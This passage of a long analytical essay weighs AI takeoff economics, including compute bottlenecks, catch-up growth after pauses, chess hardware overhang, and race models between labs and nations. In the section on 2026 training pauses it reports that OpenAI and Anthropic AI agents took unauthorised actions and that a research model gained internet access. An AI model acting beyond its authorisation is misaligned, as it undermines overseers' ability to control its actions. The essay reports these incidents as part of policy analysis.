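Another critic disputed the production function, arguing that compute and researchers are not poor substitutes. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while the number of people working on frontier AI research has grown by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, companies would by now have far more compute than their researchers could use, and would be spending a falling share of their budgets on it. The critic also imagined a company whose staff were only as good as OpenAI's median employee and thought a tenth as fast. That company would presumably progress much more slowly than OpenAI, and the critic thought it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster thinking stopped exactly at the human level.

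Davidson mostly agreed, but thought a sceptic could still answer by counting large experiments instead of compute. The number of large experiments has changed much less than total compute. The slow-thinking staff would have more compute than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. He also noted that some experiments must wait for the results of others, a delay that extra chips would not necessarily remove. Overall, he estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

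Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, 1/(1 − ρ), at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. An elasticity above 1 means that the inputs substitute well, and one below 1 means that a shortage of either holds back research.

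The first method gave an elasticity of 2.58, at which a software intelligence explosion could happen if ideas didn't become too hard to find. The second method counted experiments near the size of the largest training runs and gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

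The data don't show which of the two is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, but the second method was supposed to measure that number. A later estimate suggests that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

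### Estimates from late 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human labour or compute. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, each doubling of efficiency roughly doubles research productivity. Given the paper's estimates of how hard new ideas are to find, that is just enough to sustain the acceleration.

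The present figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that they were about four times as productive with Claude in early 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Anthropic's models were then about 16 points ahead of its February 2025 models, so a fourfold gain comes to 9% per point. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and each additional point has probably been adding more than the one before.

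Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. They assume 3× a year but cite another estimate of 10×. If that estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and progress may already have passed it. The threshold could also be higher than they calculate. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than they assume, each unit of research is producing less and the threshold is higher.

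Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more inclined to expect an acceleration after full automation. They cite estimates that each doubling of research effort produces between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of software efficiency. Progress accelerates if that number is above 1, and at the estimated rates its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. They call the evidence on compute mixed. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

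*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of compute. Both must improve fast enough for an explosion to happen on fixed hardware, and they do in 49% of the paper's simulations. Research per unit of compute is more likely to be the obstacle. It is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and its central estimate is barely above the threshold. More chips would ease this constraint, because they also increase the amount of research AI can do. However, the model covers only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out those needed for training and experiments, so the 49% figure is not evidence that experiments need little compute.

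Hardware could also limit how far an explosion goes. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until developers get more compute, and doubling T quadruples the limit. They also allow that AI systems confined to a fixed number of chips might find methods that suit small training runs, much as the earlier argument about scarcity predicts for human researchers.

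If takeoff lasts for years, extra hardware also contributes to a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more compute, which makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They leave it out of their calibration because it works more slowly. The loop also depends on how quickly chip supply grows when spending rises, which the memory shortage limits for now. A campaign that made factories quicker to build would strengthen the loop.

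### Measurements that would show an effect

Laboratories could learn a good deal about how labour and compute affect research progress by experimenting on their own teams. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, perhaps with AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

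The effect of more hardware also depends on how much research the additional AI labour does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on each run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If this pattern persists, running more copies will not speed up takeoff much, and Riché's main reason for expecting early investment to backfire is weaker.

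The table lists results that would change the estimated effect of a lasting increase in hardware.

| Measurement | Hardware shortens takeoff a lot | Hardware matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of teams with extra compute or extra AI labour | Extra labour achieves little without extra compute | Extra labour achieves nearly as much as extra compute |
| Smallest experiment that predicts what works in the largest training runs | Grows in proportion to those runs | Stays small as they grow |
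| New improvements for training runs of a fixed size | Become rare | Keep coming at the same rate |
| Research done by AI agents as a laboratory runs more copies | Keeps rising | Soon levels off |

The most useful figure for judging early spending is the share of available AI compute that goes into the largest training runs. If that share is small when AI starts to speed up research substantially, developers still have a large reserve to use during takeoff. One would also have to check whether early investment led to more factories and larger budgets, since either could cancel the benefit of using the reserve sooner.

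Most of these figures are available only inside AI companies, which publish some voluntarily. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, think governments should consider requiring companies to report how much a shortage of compute is slowing them and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

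## Does AI progress catch up after a restraint is lifted?

Every policy for slowing AI leaves developers with resources they can use when it ends, such as spare chips, better chip designs or factories that could go back to making training hardware. Opponents of slowing down often conclude that a pause just leads to catch-up growth afterwards, meaning faster-than-usual progress that returns AI towards where it would have been without the restraint. Nobody has paused AI for long enough to measure catch-up growth, so the evidence comes from other technologies, computer chess and a few weeks of interrupted training in 2026.

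### Two models of what follows a pause

In a post for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman describes two simplified possibilities. Progress might resume at its old rate, so a one-year pause would delay every later milestone by a year. Or progress might have an underlying curve that keeps rising during the pause, and developers would return to it as soon as they could. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where.

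A leading company that pauses on its own can't both keep its full lead and cause a lasting delay. If it resumes at its old pace after six months, it has lost six months of its lead. If it instead catches up to where it would have been, it keeps its lead, but the delay was only temporary.

Suppose governments halt all frontier progress for a year and then lift the restriction at once. At recent rates, effective compute would have grown about 15-fold in that year, 5× from larger training runs and 3× from better algorithms. If developers later recover a share c of the progress they missed, then

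remaining delay = 12 × (1 − c) months

jump in effective compute = 15^c

The last column of the table assumes the recovery takes three months and comes on top of the progress developers would normally make in that time.

| Catch-up | Delay that remains | Jump | Speed of progress for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 12 months | None | Normal |
| Half (c = 0.5) | 6 months | 3.9× | 3× normal |
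| Full (c = 1) | None | 15× | 5× normal |

Even with full catch-up, a pause is still useful because it delays AI that was imminent, but it removes most of the time between one stage and the next. An AI system that would have appeared four months into the pause arrives almost nine months late, but one that would have come six months after that system now follows it in about five weeks.

The jump also depends on how the restraint ends. Stein-Perlman points out that an overhang does no harm while a limit stays in place and nobody can evade it. A limit might end suddenly because the law expires, a court strikes it down or a rival's breakthrough frightens the government into repealing it. If governments relaxed it gradually, so that full recovery took a year, progress would run at two times its normal speed, not five.

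Stein-Perlman doubts that developers would catch up completely after a pause, partly because they learn from each training run. He expects a run of 10^28 operations to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he can't say how much better. Compute for the largest runs grows tenfold in about 17 months, so a pause of that length would make developers skip a full tenfold step.

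A pause also interrupts several ways in which AI progress leads to more AI progress. New models earn revenue, attract investors and researchers, generate data from their users and help with research. Stein-Perlman mentions that alarming new abilities might instead slow progress by turning the public or governments against AI, but he thinks the reinforcing effects are stronger overall.

How much developers lose in these ways depends on what the pause forbids. A company that is barred from training larger models but can still sell its existing ones keeps most of its customers, and it can keep using its existing AI agents for research. Many of the 2026 proposals would allow this, so lost revenue is a weaker reason to expect a lasting delay from them than from a general ban on AI. The lost experience with large training runs would matter in either case.

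### Pauses in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes Jeffrey Heninger's search for historical precedents in two collections: a database with 135 entries on the cost and output of technologies, and 21 case studies of technological progress. He got several hundred graphs from them.

He was looking for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. Something external, such as a war or a regulation, had to cause the pause, and the later growth had to come from an input that had improved during the pause, as chips might for AI. He found no good examples, including among technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

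The closest example of catching up was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a new record in 1947, did not really resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose extremely fast for two years, almost reaching the pre-war trend, and then stalled again. Heninger notes that few people spent much money on this contest. If the record had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

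Optical cables fit the pattern better, but progress on them paused for a technical reason, since the next generation needed three design changes at once. Prohibition in the United States was imposed from outside the industry, and general industrial methods improved while it lasted. Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

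Heninger found no example of full catch-up, but this is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest. A technology can show whether progress catches up only if it stopped for an outside reason while an important input kept improving, and few did. If there were three such technologies, and half of all such pauses end in full catch-up, there would still be about a one in eight chance of finding no example.

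A reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another case in the online discussion of Heninger's post. The treaty limited the construction of battleships, but engineers kept improving aircraft, and the United States built aircraft carriers at an enormous rate after the treaty system collapsed. Heninger found one set of figures that seemed to show catch-up growth for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He did not trust the figures, which seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thought the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. Another reader agreed, pointing out that the United States built the carriers because of a war with Japan and would have built many ships in any such war.

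AI may also be unusual if, as the reader of AI Impacts objected, its main bottleneck is compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record gives this objection some support, because speed depended heavily on the engine, and engines kept improving during the pause, so progress partly caught up. But racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a pause in racing could not slow their development. AI companies buy a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a pause in AI could slow chip development.

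Heninger suggests other reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Investors lose interest in a technology after a ban, and researchers move to other fields and take longer to return. Governments also seldom restore the old rules completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with guidelines in 1975, but the rules are still stricter than they were before the halt.

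Heninger thinks a temporary ban on AI would probably last longer than planned too, because the people who won it would still be there to defend it. He cites a study of closely decided American referendums, in which about 40% of the policies survived for a century and most of the rest ended within a few decades. Campaigners for a ten-year pause should therefore plan for its end even if they expect to renew it.

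### Modern chess software on old computers

Chess shows how much of hardware's potential can go unused. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) pitted Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, against older programs and slowed-down versions of itself in about 10,000 games. The slower versions could examine fewer positions, as they would on an older machine.

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. One researcher's test suggested that the chess program Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. The researcher put the gap between hardware and software at about ten years, or 100 to 1,000 times the compute.

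A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the same researcher measured how many positions Stockfish could examine per second on old computers, instead of relying on general processor speed ratings. This moved the estimated date when Stockfish could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Chess programs of the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so a gap of nearly ten years remained. The hardware comparisons for the earliest years could be off by a factor of a few.

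So a computer can run far better programs than anyone yet knows how to write. If someone had given programmers Stockfish in 1997, chess programs would have improved immediately. But nobody had paused chess research, and the test does not show how soon those programmers could have written Stockfish themselves. Its developers test each change in thousands of fast games, which would have taken much longer on 1997 computers.

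The opposite test is closer to what would happen after a full pause, when developers would have new chips but old methods. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish won all 1,000 games of a match against an older program, Rebel 6. Faster hardware may have made Rebel much stronger, but it did not make up for the software progress Rebel had missed. If a pause stopped research as well as training, developers would probably still be behind where they would have been without it when it ended.

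A jump in compute also doesn't necessarily produce an equally large jump in ability. In the second Stockfish test, halving the compute lowered the program's rating by only 14 points at the highest speed, but by 335 at the lowest. AI may respond to compute quite differently. Even within chess, a program based on a neural network, the type of software behind today's leading AI, handled slow machines worse than Stockfish 8 did.

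### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after their AI agents took unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its large frontier run did not restart until August 28, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

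OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. This time it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused training for several weeks in the reinforcement-learning environments it considered riskier. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but the company was still reviewing some environments. It also suspended some tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

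We can learn very little about catch-up growth from these pauses. At 15× a year, effective compute grows about 11% in two weeks, too little to notice among the other differences between successive models. Both companies kept doing other research. They also paused at about the same time, so neither can serve as a comparison for the other.

Release dates also don't show whether progress catches up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, but the post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the model had probably finished training well before then. If so, any delay would appear in a later model. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks might be slightly more informative, but effective compute grows by only about 37% in six weeks.

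The pauses do illustrate how a restraint can slow progress even after it is lifted. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's compute, and the total grew 2.5× a year, offsetting it would take about ten weeks of growth, several times the length of either pause. The overhead probably doesn't apply to much of its compute, so the real delay should be smaller. But as with the DNA experiments, work resumed under stricter rules, which makes full catch-up less likely.

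### What keeps growing during a pause

In *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in 2023 but published later, RobertM complained that people who warn about overhangs often leave their conclusion unclear. The post separates four possible claims. Overhang might make a pause harmful on balance, or only less helpful than it looks. It might also be a reason not to campaign for a pause, either because the campaign would damage safety advocates' reputation or because their effort would do more good elsewhere. Only the first claim is a reason to reject a pause that governments were willing to impose anyway.

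RobertM thinks this position needs two premises: that most alignment progress must come from studying models already close to superhuman, and that the rebound after a pause would be so fast that researchers would have made less progress by the time AI reaches a given level than they would have without the pause. RobertM disputes the second premise because people who hold the first tend to expect takeoff to last only a couple of years. For researchers to lose much of that time, developers would have to use up the overhang within months.

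The worked example assumes that developers catch up in three months. RobertM doubts they could. A pause would reduce investment in chips, algorithms, tools and staff all at once, and some of the missing work has to be done in sequence. The table shows how much of a one-year pause developers could recover if only some of these inputs kept growing. It leaves out what developers would lose by skipping training runs.

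| What grows at its usual rate during the pause | Jump afterwards | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | 10.2 months |
| Compute per dollar, with algorithms improving at half speed | 2.6× | 7.8 months |
| Compute per dollar and algorithms | 4.5× | 5.4 months |
| Compute per dollar, algorithms and the money available for a training run | 15× | None |

A reader of RobertM's post calculated that effective compute could jump 32,000-fold at the end of a three-year pause, assuming that chips and algorithms each improved 64-fold and spending rose eightfold. The figure for chips is much too high. At the rates in the table, chips would improve 3.3-fold in three years and algorithms 27-fold, so with the same increase in spending the jump would be about 700-fold. Without a pause, effective compute would have grown about 3,400-fold, so developers would still be about seven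 months behind where they would have been. But a 700-fold increase would be alarming if it came quickly.

The reader also objected that a real pause would probably limit only the largest training runs, while other research continued. This objection is harder to answer. Another reader agreed, and thought such a pause would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. Existing models are valuable enough to keep attracting money for research, and weaker companies could use the time to learn what the leaders already know. This criticism applies more to a compute cap than to a policy that also restricts research and chip production.

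### Does restraining AI also slow the hardware?

Heninger and RobertM both expected a pause to slow chip development, because AI companies would buy fewer chips. In a later online discussion, a critic called overhang arguments almost indefensible now that AI progress has greatly sped up chip manufacturing. Another participant mentioned the nuclear plants that companies are building or restarting to power data centres.

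The surge in chip spending in 2026 and the long contracts for memory support them. One of RobertM's critics pointed out that video games first created the market for such hardware. Games would still fund some progress during a pause, but they would not pay for gigawatt data centres.

The link between AI and chip improvement is also a problem for advocates of acceleration. Spending early lengthens takeoff only if it doesn't speed up chip improvement much. But if a pause would slow chip improvement, a spending campaign should speed it up.

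Chip supply would respond slowly, however, because factories and data centres take years to build and buyers have signed long contracts. Suppose installed compute grows 2.5× a year, and a pause cuts this to 1.3× after a one-year delay. A one-year pause would then end with as many chips as there would have been without it, while a three-year pause would end with 4.2 times the starting amount instead of 15.6 times. So the demand argument hardly applies to short pauses, though these also create a smaller overhang.

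It also has little bearing on pauses that restrict training but not inference. If companies can still sell access to existing models, they will want chips to run them, and they could later use some of those chips for training. The same goes for a pause in one country, since buyers elsewhere could take the chips that companies there no longer want. Companies that expect a pause to end soon may also keep buying chips to be ready to resume training.

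Even a collapse in demand might not remove the overhang if it left the glut of cheap hardware that Howell warned about. Manufacturers would invest less in the next generation, but the first developers to resume training could buy a lot of compute cheaply.

The argument also fails if a pause starts so late that existing chips are enough to defeat it. One participant in the online discussion worried that governments will act only once AI has put many people out of work. By then AI might be almost able to automate AI research, and a small improvement in algorithms could defeat the pause without new hardware. The critic of overhang arguments replied that this scenario requires several unlikely things to happen together, and that governments might act earlier for other reasons, such as a frightening accident.

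### Measuring catch-up growth

Laboratories could test how much skipping training runs hinders catching up. Two teams would develop the same new kind of model and finish with equally large runs, but one would work up to that size in steps while the other jumped straight to it. If the second team's model is nearly as good, skipping runs doesn't hinder catching up much. The model would have to be new to both teams, because otherwise they could use what others had learned at full scale.

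Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of its size in 2018. Developers could answer a similar question by training a model with 2023 methods and 2026 compute, then comparing it with a current model. A small difference in capability would mean that compute can replace most of the research that a pause prevents.

The companies probably already have some of the relevant information. Before the next pause, a developer could record when it expects its models to reach certain scores, then publish how late the models were. The pause would have to last several months for the delay to stand out from ordinary forecasting errors. Chipmakers' order books would also show whether customers cancelled their purchases, postponed them or kept buying.

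Another test would come if the US lifted its export controls and Chinese developers could suddenly buy as many advanced chips as they wanted. Researchers could then measure how quickly those developers' models improved. These developers would probably catch up faster than the leading companies could recover from a worldwide pause, because Chinese developers can learn from models that already exist elsewhere.

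## Does more compute intensify the race or protect a lead?

Lifting export controls would also narrow the American lead in compute, and people disagree about whether this lead makes AI safer. A developer far ahead of its rivals could pause to test its models without losing its lead, or use its extra chips to go even faster. More compute can also change how many rivals there are and how close they are to each other.

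### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

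Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal, which gives

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

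If the enmity e is 0.8 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 25%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises that to 50%.

Adding teams narrows the average gap between the top two. When μ equals e, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

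The model does not include compute, but we can consider how adding it would change the results. Suppose that doubling every team's compute raises every team's capability by the same amount, as it would on the logarithmic scale that Ho and colleagues use. The gaps between teams would stay the same, and the leader would be just as careful as before. So the effect of more compute depends on who gets it. Cheap chips for everyone could let laggards catch up and new teams enter, both of which make the leader less careful. The leader would be more careful if it alone got extra chips.

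That last result depends on the assumption that the teams in the model care about who finishes first and whether the AI is safe, but not about when it arrives. This favours the result because it makes precautions the best use of a leader's spare time.

### What happens when compute gets cheaper

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add compute to a similar contest. Each player buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. A player's odds of avoiding disaster are

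odds = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ

where performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β. The exponent θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises.

If a player multiplies both kinds of compute by four, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, those odds rise by 41% if θ is 0.5 but fall by 29% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical players can change how they split their compute, cheaper compute also makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if it is smaller. Nobody has measured θ for systems that could cause a catastrophe, but anyone who expects alignment to get much harder as AI improves should expect cheaper compute to make a race more dangerous.

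Jensen and colleagues also modelled making compute cheaper for one player. A large enough subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the other players can hardly compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely by provoking the others to cut corners. Even subsidising a player who is somewhat more worried about safety than its rival often makes disaster more likely.

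These results come from numerical tests of many cases, not from proofs. Players also cannot enter or leave the contest in the model, so we cannot use it to learn whether cheap compute attracts new ones. Jensen and colleagues point out that the result for large subsidies would not strictly hold if players wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake, as many governments and companies do.

### Competition between companies

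If abundant compute did attract new developers, it would probably make the race worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize that favours whoever arrives early. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. With two labs, each spends 11%, and the chance that they cause a catastrophe during takeoff is 53%. With three labs, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%.

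These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three labs would choose 50%. But the direction of the figures fits the older model, because with each additional lab, every lab has one more rival to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates.

Recent growth in compute does not seem to have brought many new competitors to the frontier. Stanford HAI (2026) estimates that global AI compute has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, but the five largest American cloud companies have increased their share of it. New developers can still rent chips, as established ones do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. Even so, the evidence that compute growth leads to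 larger investments is much stronger than the evidence that it brings in new competitors.

MacCarthy and Klaus think that slower data-centre construction would ease the pressure on AI companies to spend so much on training. They describe the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, with each spending huge sums because it fears that its rival will. If data centres become scarcer, training a new model will cost more, and a rival's investment will be less likely to produce a model good enough to take customers away. Companies could then spend less on training and use their chips to serve customers, which is what brings in revenue.

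MacCarthy and Klaus are worried about wasted money, not catastrophe, and think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. They note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest model, has levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. Higher training costs might well persuade companies to stop if they are competing for customers, but will deter a company less if it believes that the next model could automate AI research, because it then has much more to gain.

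Scarcity could also intensify the race. Suppose two companies have 50 units of compute each. If chips are plentiful and one company buys 10 more, it has 20% more compute than its rival. If the supply is fixed and it takes the 10 units from its rival, it has 60 to the rival's 40, or 50% more. Each purchase then widens the gap more, and a company that declines to bid can fall further behind. Higher prices discourage bidding, but the large advance payments for memory chips suggest that companies are bidding hard anyway.

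Competition for chips may intensify even if construction continues. Epoch AI expects the top labs to use a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. Once they use most of it, a lab that grows faster than total chip production will do so largely by getting chips that would otherwise have gone to another top lab.

However, companies can bid against each other for chips without racing to skip precautions. The danger depends on what a company cuts when it runs short of compute. MacCarthy and Klaus expect it to cut training, but it might instead cut safety research, which brings in no revenue.

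A rule that binds every lab would probably reduce the pressure more than any change in the supply of chips. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows down on its own, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. If all three labs have to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to 54%. Adding a common limit on speed would bring it down to 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects little slowing from it.

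### The American lead in compute

The United States has far more AI compute than China, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. China's share is smaller in Epoch AI's ownership estimates, because they leave out smuggled chips, and larger in Epoch AI's older count of computing clusters.

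| Measure, all from Epoch AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership at the end of 2025 | 71% for the five largest cloud companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Performance of known computing clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

Smuggling explains part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 12% of the 17.1 million Stanford HAI counts worldwide.

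China cannot soon close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. According to another Epoch AI analysis, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much fast memory as China could supply that year.

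American export controls are the main reason China cannot simply buy enough chips to close the compute gap, but Beijing's own restrictions now contribute too. Tom's Hardware reports that in early 2026 American rules allowed Chinese customers to order Nvidia's H200 only for use inside China, while Beijing told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Together, these rules left very little that Nvidia could sell to Chinese customers, and the company told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

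A change in export policy could shrink the lead quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million would provide one and a half times all the compute China has now.

A lead in chips gives a shorter lead in models, because followers can learn from leaders. The United States hosts 7.2 times as much compute as China. If both countries used the same share for training, and the compute needed to match a given capability fell 3× a year, Chinese developers would reach each level 1.8 years after American ones. If it fell 20× a year, MIRI's central estimate for catch-up, the lag would be eight months. Open models may trail the leading models by a similar amount. The advocates of a hardware moratorium quoted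 earlier estimate that open models lag by between a few months and a couple of years.

### Whether a lead buys caution

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would barely reduce the American lead, which it puts at about tenfold in compute, or one to two years. It estimates that the rules American legislators were then considering would add 1–2% to the cost of training, so an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large. Chip exports affect the lead far more. The post cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large chip sales to China.

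Training compute grows 5× a year, so a 2% loss sets a developer back by less than five days, and a 10% loss by about three weeks. The argument is convincing for testing, reporting and whistleblower rules, but not for the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei has in mind. A slowdown that long could use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too, which is one reason he also wants coordination with China.

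A government with a lead in AI might not use it to be more cautious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe may not matter. If a disaster would hurt both countries equally whoever caused it, and each expects the other to go ahead anyway, then each faces the same disaster whether it races or waits, and its choice depends only on the disadvantage of coming second. But this reasoning fails if a country thinks that its rival might wait, or that more time would make its own AI safer.

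Other models leave more room for restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, the leader stops at some distance ahead and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. A leader may therefore pause out of self-interest and let its lead disappear. It stops because it fears disaster, so extra chips would not make a leader pause if it did not believe in the danger.

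Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are less likely to show restraint if they can hide their progress for longer, since a cheater can get further ahead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that more information makes races more dangerous, but in their model teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. Real companies and governments can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is probably the better guide.

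A large lead may also make the follower less willing to wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, and assumes that a country which races has an 85% chance of racing safely. The table combines that figure with invented numbers to show each country's expected payoff if the other waited, counting a safe win as 1 and a disaster as 0. In this example, the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both countries wait, and either can raise its own chance by ten points by racing alone.

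| Value of coming second | Leader waits | Leader races | Follower waits | Follower races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Both countries do better by waiting if second place is still worth something, but if it is worth nothing, the leader would still wait and the follower would not. Whether an American lead would produce caution therefore depends on how much China would fear losing, as well as how safe Washington feels.

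The larger problem is that the United States as a country holds the lead over China, but companies make most of the decisions about speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, how careful the leading team is depends on how far ahead it is of the next team. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the next team is another American company a few months behind. Giving the United States as a whole more chips doesn't widen that gap. The national lead can allow more caution only if the companies agree to slow down together or the government makes them.

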